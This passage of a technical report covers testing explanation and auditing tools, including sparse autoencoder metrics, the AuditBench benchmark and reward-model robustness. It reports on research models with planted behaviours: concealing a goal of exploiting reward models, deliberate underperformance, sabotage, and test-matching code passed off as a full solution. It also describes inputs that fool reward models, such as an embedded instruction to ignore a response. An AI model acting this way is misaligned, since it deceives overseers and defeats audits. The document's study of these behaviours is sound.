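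On all these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps also highlighted the correct object. For example, with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map concentrated on the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. These images serve as kill witnesses because the tester knows in advance that the two networks should have different maps.

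This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. They mostly showed example maps instead of measuring average differences, and did not examine the shuffled-label test. They accept the principle behind the original tests, that a method cannot explain a model if its output does not depend on that model.

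On ordinary photographs, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, so a sensible-looking map of such a photograph is not evidence that the network has learned anything sensible. Passing the test also does not show that a method is accurate. Both methods passed on the new tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to show which saliency method is better.

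### Comparing equally accurate models

A random network is an extreme mutant. In practice, people often have to choose between several good models that predict about equally well but may rely on different information. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses one to test two popular attribution methods.

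One method, SHAP, takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the input variables. The other, LIME, fits a simple model to the predictions for inputs close to the one it is explaining. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict house prices in California from eight variables, and 85 to predict the quality of red wines from eleven. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best model's error, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. Then they shifted one variable at a time in 50 test inputs and checked five relations.

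| What should hold | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the variable with the highest score changes the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top variable, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top variables, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
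| Shifting a variable with a score near zero hardly changes the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of shifting the top two variables are in roughly the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The percentages are violation rates. Random scores would violate the first relation about half the time, so both methods provide information about which variables matter. The last row shows that the sizes of the scores are less trustworthy than their order.

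The third relation applies only when two explanations disagree. SHAP explanations disagreed in 10% to 12% of comparisons, and the models' behaviour usually did not match the disagreement. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences come from the attribution method rather than the models. With LIME, the wine models had the same top variable in over 99% of comparisons, leaving almost nothing to test. One variable may really dominate, or LIME may hide differences between the models, and the experiment cannot show which.

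None of these relations is strictly necessary, as the two-input model shows. Suppose the weights are (1, 5), the input is (2, 0.1), and the two variables are unrelated and average zero. SHAP gives scores of 1 × 2 = 2 and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But shifting the first variable by 1 changes the prediction by 1, while shifting the second by 1 changes it by 5, so SHAP violates the first relation. If the second variable were zero, its score would be zero and SHAP would also violate the fourth relation. In both cases SHAP correctly calculates each variable's contribution relative to the average, but the relations test how sensitive the prediction is to a change in each variable.

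Spieker and colleagues likewise warn that a violation need not mean that the attribution method is faulty. It is still a reason not to use the scores to predict what would happen if a variable changed. The experiment covered two small tables of data and one size of shift, and none of the models that made it into the two sets were neural networks.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Attribution methods explain one prediction at a time, whereas researchers use sparse autoencoders to study many inputs at once. Let *x* be a model's activation at one point in the network, written as a list of *n* numbers. The autoencoder approximates it as

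*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d*ⱼ is an item in the learned dictionary, which is a direction in the space of activations. The number *z*ⱼ is how strongly that item is active, and *b* is a constant. The part that calculates the *z* values from *x* is the encoder, and the part that holds the directions is the decoder. There are usually many more items than numbers in the activation (*m* is much larger than *n*), but only a few items are active at once. A common training objective is to minimise

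‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many items, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers often report the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without containing the concepts the model uses. Suppose a model represents two concepts by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are present, giving the activation (1, 1). The autoencoder could reconstruct this perfectly using one item for each concept, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or using a single diagonal item of length 1 at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41. If the two concepts usually occur together, training favours the diagonal item, although it corresponds to neither concept alone.

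### Random models that score like trained ones

Researchers therefore also measure whether the items are interpretable, usually automatically. A language model reads passages in which an item is active and describes what they have in common. The same model or another one then uses that description to predict where the item will be active in other passages. Accurate predictions give the item a high interpretability score.

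Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on this score that Adebayo and colleagues had run on saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions and scored 100 items from each. The random models are mutants in this report's terms, though Heap and colleagues call them null models.

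The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. The interpretability score did distinguish a third version, which scored close to chance. In that version, Heap and colleagues replaced the model's representation of each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The random version still receives the same input whenever a word recurs, and this regularity may be enough to produce items that a language model can describe.

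Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the two versions with another measurement, how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, most items responded to one token or a few, even in late layers.

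Defenders of sparse autoencoders pointed to that difference when the paper first appeared, under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed how researchers evaluate autoencoders and predicted that the items from random models would prove much worse. Another pointed out that items that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, and that all three items sampled from random models in the paper's appendix were of this kind.

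Commenters also quoted a check that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token items, but could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the trained model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce. The later version of the paper by Heap and colleagues is compatible with these replies. They changed the title to focus on the metrics and wrote that their results do not show that sparse autoencoders fail to learn anything meaningful from trained models.

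### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues changed the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and changed the autoencoder. In this experiment the metrics take the place of the test suite, and each altered autoencoder is a mutant that a good metric should kill by giving it a lower score. Korznikov and colleagues call the altered versions baselines. They made three:

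- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, so the autoencoder learns only when to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).
- The frozen encoder has fixed random weights that largely determine when each item is active, and learns the directions and activation thresholds.

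The tests measured probing and causal editing as well as reconstruction and interpretability. Probing classifies texts using the single item most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing transfers item activity from one word to another. A successful edit might make the model state that Paris is in Japan while it still states that people in Paris speak French. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

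The best altered version scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The best altered version scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 on both for the trained autoencoder. Each comparison uses the altered version that did best on that metric, and no single version matched the trained autoencoder on every metric. The next table gives the averages of three runs for one autoencoder design, BatchTopK, on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

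| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Across two designs and three sets of activations, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the altered ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The metrics therefore killed most of the mutants. Each version was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions were equally good. Many of the differences were surprisingly small, given how much of each altered autoencoder was random.

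The three mutants are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its length. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces this component to about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These losses are modest, so autoencoders whose directions are close to random still score well on these metrics. But the versions with frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have a fully trained encoder, which can learn to activate an item on related passages even if the item's direction is arbitrary.

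A more basic problem with the causal-editing score is that an edit that changes nothing gets 0.5, the average of 0 for the target fact and 1 for the other facts. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen version on Llama scored 0.485, even though its explained variance was zero and its probing results were at chance. Similar editing scores on those activations therefore provide almost no information about the autoencoders' dictionaries.

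### Synthetic activations with known features

Researchers can also generate activations whose correct dictionary they know. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features and combined about 20 of them to make each activation of 100 numbers. They then trained four autoencoder designs with matching settings of 3,200 dictionary items and about 20 active at once.

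In the easier version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as found if some item has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK allows the same number of items for every activation, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

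In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Both figures can be true because some features occur far more often than others. The frequencies were spread evenly on a log scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common 8% of features account for about 1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most activations fairly well while missing nearly all the rare features. If the concept that matters for safety is rare, a high explained variance gives little reason to expect that the dictionary contains it.

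These synthetic features occurred independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a synthetic benchmark with related features, and TopK again came closest to the true ones. On real activations, however, the altered versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage comes from the simplified synthetic setting. Their evidence does not establish this, because it relies on metrics that they themselves consider unable to certify meaningful features. TopK may still recover more real features than the other designs, even if these metrics do not detect it.

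### A weak metric or a useless tool

Results like these can show that a metric is too weak, because a bad autoencoder can score well on it. This removes a reason to trust sparse autoencoders, but it is not evidence that they are useless. To show that they are useless, researchers would have to try good autoencoders on a task with a known answer and find that they did no better than a simpler alternative. Korznikov and colleagues explicitly describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

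Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the most detailed evidence about the metrics. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, then checked whether each metric ranked them in order of their true quality. The comparison also included an artificial autoencoder built from the correct features, which should score highest.

Probing did reasonably well. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true quality of the dictionary when the concepts involved features the autoencoders could be expected to learn. The Spurious Correlation Removal metric did badly. It trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then deletes the dictionary items associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of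 the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 items, its correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

Chanin also checked relations that need no knowledge of the true features, though without calling them metamorphic. More training should normally improve an autoencoder, and scoring the same autoencoder twice should give the same result. Scores for Spurious Correlation Removal and a related metric, Targeted Probe Perturbation, fell during training when the metrics were set to delete 500 items. At another setting, repeated Targeted Probe Perturbation scores had a standard deviation of 23% of their average. Chanin advises against using either metric. Probing was the most reliable of the other metrics, but on one kind of synthetic task it scored almost every trained autoencoder above 0.99, even though the autoencoders varied widely in true quality.

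A metric can rank trained autoencoders in roughly the right order and still give a high score to one with a random dictionary, which helps explain why probing showed a good correlation but responded weakly to random parts. Chanin could not test the interpretability or causal-editing scores on synthetic data, because both need real language.

The evidence on whether sparse autoencoders are useful is mixed. Chanin cites studies in which simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders at classifying texts and steering a model's behaviour. But *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares learned items with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity on tasks such as matching statements in formal mathematics. The learned items were significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random dictionary did worse than the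 model's ordinary activations, so spreading the information over many sparse items did not help by itself.

That comparison replaced the whole encoder with a random one, so its mutant kept less of what the autoencoder had learned than a mutant with a frozen decoder does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used random decoders on models that process images. Fully trained autoencoders reconstructed the activations better in every setting and used fewer active items. These results confirm that training the decoder improves reconstruction, but they don't show that the resulting items match concepts.

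A tester can also examine the items directly. An item that represents a meaning should stay active when a text expresses that meaning in other words. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in TopK autoencoders as sensitivity, the probability that an item active in the original text remains active in a paraphrase. This is a metamorphic test, although they do not call it one. The original text is the source case, the paraphrase is the follow-up case, and an item that switches off violates the relation.

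When the limit on how many items the autoencoder could use for each activation of the language model GPT-2 rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare items fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose the limit by reconstruction alone would therefore have picked the setting where rare items were least dependable.

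Paraphrasing mostly switched off items that had barely made it into the active set. It removed 94.1% of the active items closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active items ranked above their closest competitors. This raised the sensitivity of rare items by 8.83 percentage points and had little effect on reconstruction.

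Some of these violations are false alarms. If an item represents a particular word or grammatical form, it should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word or form. A low sensitivity score is a reason to look at what the item responds to before relying on it. None of these tests measures whether the items help an auditor find a problem hidden in a model. Researchers can check that by planting a problem themselves.

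## Testing auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

Before releasing a language model, a developer may audit it for unintended harmful tendencies. To test whether an auditing tool helps, researchers train a known behaviour into a model, give the model to an investigator who hasn't been told the behaviour, and see whether the investigator names it. They usually call the altered model a model organism and don't describe the exercise as mutation testing, but it has the same design. The planted behaviour corresponds to the fault, the auditing tool to the test, and naming the behaviour to killing the mutant.

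Human teams carried out some of the early tests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind auditing game with a model that exploited errors in reward models and concealed this aim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that three of the four teams discovered the aim. A game with one mutant and four teams gives little evidence about which tools work best, and the teams cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models to audit.

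### The models and the investigator

AuditBench has 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that had it.

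Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to discourage this. Imitation training gave a model only good replies to copy, while contrast training also gave it bad replies to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of further training produced 56 models.

A mutation test also needs evidence that each fault is present. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all of them showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. The evidence is weaker for the smaller versions they released, which are based on Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much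 more often than the unaltered Qwen did. Only 7 passed. If an auditor misses the behaviour in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model rarely shows it.

The investigator in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge decides whether any of them is right. The investigator audits each model 16 times with each tool.

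### What 896 runs can show

Each overall success rate therefore comes from 56 × 16 = 896 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Any of the top three tools, without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
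| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools change how the agent gets text from the model. With text completion, the model continues a passage outside a conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's, and with prefilling, it continues a reply whose opening words the agent has chosen. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. The agent did no better with them than with ordinary chat when it wrote each input itself.

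Tools that read or alter the model's activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. Honesty steering, which shifts the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made the agent much less successful.

The 896 runs are not 896 independent observations, because 16 of them audit the same model and 64 concern the same behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same behaviour, the runs are worth about

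896 ÷ (1 + 63*ρ)

independent ones. If *ρ* were 0.5, that would be about 28 runs, and the 95% margin of error on the 35.5% would be about 18 percentage points. Treating all 896 runs as independent gives a margin of only 3 points.

Comparisons between tools are more precise than this, since every tool faces the same models. But the models cover only 14 behaviours, which is little evidence of how a tool would do on new ones. On the easiest group of models, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This is weak evidence that they are better in general, since a fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 14 tosses about 40% of the time.

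The rates may also be slightly too high for new behaviours, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the behaviours.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can reveal a behaviour without helping the agent name it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They also examined the tools without the agent, by showing a judge the tool's output and the true behaviour and asking whether the output pointed to that behaviour. The tool's evidence must reach the agent's final list of guesses, just as a wrong internal state must reach a program's output before a test can kill the mutant.

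The agent often barely used the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without batches. Batches of completions reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but when the agent had to write the inputs itself, it named those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Some tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead of the planted behaviour. When the agent had Petri's summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. With Petri, the agent detected deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

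In other cases the agent had a useful clue but did not follow it up. When given an impossible programming problem, one model writes code that only reproduces the expected test results and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed active features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

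Sparse autoencoders helped an auditing agent investigate a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it saw active features about AI governance, asked the model about policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 of 16.

AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the investigator using it. Its results are good evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 gained little from sparse autoencoders in the form it received them, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent or an experienced researcher could do with the same information.

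### How planting affects the ranking of tools

The best tool for one group of models may be useless for another. The next table shows how the five tools that read or alter activations changed the average success rate compared with ordinary chat.

| Planted with | Further training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 either way |
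| Documents | Contrast | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Contrast | −3.8 |

A tester would have recommended these tools after using only the first group, but rejected them after using only the last.

The success of text completion in batches depended even more on the planting method. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with imitation training and 82.6% on those with contrast training. All four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of 31.4% on conversation-trained models ((4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6)/2). A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write similar documents when asked to continue a text. On conversation-trained models with contrast training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

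This raises the objection that the tools may be detecting the planting, not the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models that researchers had trained further on a single narrow topic. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, before and after this training, and calculated the average change in its activations:

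*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after training − *h*ⱼ before training)

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at the *j*th token of a passage, in a middle layer. The change *δ*ⱼ should reveal little about the topic if the training affects the model only when the topic comes up. But when Minder and colleagues converted *δ*ⱼ into words, many of the words were about the topic. When they added *δ*ⱼ to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions, the model produced text similar to its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking started writing about cakes.

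An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Training on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that does well on narrowly trained models might therefore miss a harmful tendency that a model learned from varied data.

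Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same topic, so the model can reduce its training error by always favouring that topic. When they removed this bias, all three models they examined predicted the training data worse, but two of them predicted ordinary text better.

### Varying the planting method

One way to answer the objection is to plant each behaviour in several ways and see whether a tool still finds it. Minder and colleagues also recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their experiments, adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models sometimes also learned the false facts less well, so a tester who dilutes the data has to check that the model still learned the behaviour.

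In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of planting behaviours in two small language models. They used three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the methods produced each behaviour about equally often. AuditBench did not control for this, so some of its models may be easier to audit just because they show their behaviour more often.

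Even with this control, the planting method made a large difference. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time when the researchers had planted the behaviour directly, but 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it by imitating the replies of another altered model. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviours harder to find. In eight comparisons, it lowered the success of activation oracles twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The planting method that made behaviours easiest to find also varied with the behaviour and the underlying model, so no single correction can turn a result from one method into a prediction for another.

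Planting can also make a behaviour unrealistically hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into words. The lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. If careless training damages a model, testers may wrongly blame the tool for missing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's general knowledge, conversation and reasoning as well as its planted behaviour.

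Such checks can reveal faults that nobody meant to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit records and found that in 20.3% of them the model had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Errors in the contrast training data had caused this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests.

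Varying the planting method does not show which version is most like a fault that arises by accident. A tool's average result also depends on how many models the tester includes for each method. It is safer to report the result for every method and give particular weight to the lowest. Even then, the test covers only behaviours that somebody thought of and described beforehand.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They gave an agent a record of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Access to activation oracles,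 sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

This result should lower confidence that success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, but the task was also different. The agent started with a known behaviour and had to find its cause, whereas an auditor has to discover the behaviour. A tool could help auditors discover behaviours even if it reveals little about their causes.

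### False alarms and fault-free models

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an audit reports a fault in a sound model. The agent must list ten guesses and is not penalised for wrong ones. If an agent knew the 14 behaviours and always listed the same ten, it would succeed on 10/14 ≈ 71% of the models without examining any of them, which is better than the best real tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have the list, but the example shows why a success rate alone is not enough to judge a tool.

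*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool that is a small addition to a model's weights and makes the model describe behaviours it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours. It scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison, although the best tool in AuditBench's corrected results reaches 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues also report a high rate of false alarms, because the tool often describes behaviours from its training when the model being tested doesn't have them. AuditBench has no sound models on which these false alarms would lower the tool's score.

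False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and two audits each flag 58% of the faulty models. AuditBench would give them the same score even if one flagged 5% of the sound models and the other flagged half. Of 1,000 models, each audit flags 58 faulty ones. The first also flags 45 sound models, so 56% of its alarms are genuine. The second flags 450 sound models, so only 11% of its alarms are genuine.

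Some studies include fault-free models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of investigators two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three benign models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase of the game, the investigators wrongly flagged all three benign models. The opposing team had designed these models to cause false alarms, so the result may not be typical of audits, but it shows that harmless peculiarities can mislead people who expect to find a fault.

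In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly, and added two benign models. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly, but the agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Two benign models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. An auditor that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear both about one time in twenty.

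Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent could read the training data and question the model, and it gave each model a risk score. It audited eight harmful models and five benign ones 20 times each. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, or one false alarm in the 100 audits of benign models. Raising the risk-score threshold enough to avoid that false alarm reduced detection to 6.2%.

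A benchmark like AuditBench could measure false alarms if it included models that had received just as much extra training on harmless material. Otherwise, an auditing agent might identify the faulty models by noticing that they had been trained further. The agent would also need the option to report that it had found nothing. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 5%, it would have to be tested on 59 different sound models and raise no false alarms. That is slightly more than the number of faulty models AuditBench has now.

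## Testing reward models

Developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, so scoring errors can cause persistent flaws in the trained model's behavior. A reward model should be both stable and sensitive. Its scores should stay the same when an edit preserves a response's meaning and quality, and change when an edit makes the response better or worse.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a reward model works, since a model that gives every solution the same score is perfectly stable. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested two reward models that score mathematical solutions from 0 to 1. Rewording or padding a solution nearly always changed its score by less than 0.1. The researchers also paired solutions with unrelated questions, which made them worthless as answers. Skywork's model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, but Qwen's mostly left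 its score unchanged. The two models would have scored almost equally on a stability test alone.

### Which difference to test

When a reward model learns from people's choices between two responses to a prompt, the usual formula converts its scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ into the probability that people prefer response 1:

Pr(1 preferred to 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

The formula depends only on the margin, *r*₁ − *r*₂, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change its result. People's choices therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. In this invented example, response 1 is better.

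| | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| An edit raises the worse response by 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| An edit raises the worse response by 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| An edit raises both responses by 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

If the edits preserve quality, the second row is a clear failure, because the reward model now prefers the worse response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as this kind of reversal when people would still rank the two edited responses in the original order. In one example, the reward model changed its preference after the researchers appended a false warning to a correct answer and a false assurance of safety to a wrong one. The warning arguably makes the correct answer worse, but people should still prefer that answer.

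A test that counts only reversals would miss the third row, where the preference has almost disappeared. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the probabilities before and after an edit. It uses a sign-flip test, like the one Jahan and colleagues applied to pairs of training runs, and measures the size of the fall by dividing its average by the standard deviation of the changes. A reward model fails if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a limit chosen by the tester.

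The shift in the last row is harmless if the edit changed the prompt, because responses to different prompts are not compared with each other. If the edit changed the responses, the shift matters, because the original and edited versions answer the same prompt. The reward model would prefer the edited version of either response with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.77, and a language model trained on these scores would learn to make that edit everywhere. A tester should therefore edit both responses to check the ranking, and also compare each response with its own edited version to check for an undeserved increase in score.

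### Rewording the inputs

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, start from the relation

*RM*(*x*, *y*) ≈ *RM*(*x̃*, *ỹ*)

where *RM* is the reward model's score, *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, and the tildes mark the edited versions. They admit that few edits preserve quality exactly. Putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which would justify a lower score. They therefore mainly test whether the better response still scores higher after the edit.

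The benchmark applies 28 edits to RewardBench, an existing collection of response pairs. Controlled edits use fixed templates, naturalistic edits imitate the noise in real inputs, and domain-targeted edits are specific to code, mathematics or safety. The table shows how often one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, preferred the better response; guessing would score 50%.

| Family | Edit | Before | After |
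|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Add spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Controlled | Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Naturalistic | Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Domain-targeted | Swap the answer formats of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions | 95% | 73% |
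| Domain-targeted | Add the comment "bad" to each line of the better code and "good" to each line of the worse code | 93% | 22% |
| Domain-targeted | Add the comment "bad" to each line of both | 93% | 93% |

The format swap exposes a flaw in the original benchmark. Every correct mathematical solution had its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under a heading, so a reward model could score well partly by recognising the box. The two comment edits show that it matters whether an edit affects both responses equally. Neither changes what the code does, but this model preferred the worse code in 78% of pairs when the comments differed.

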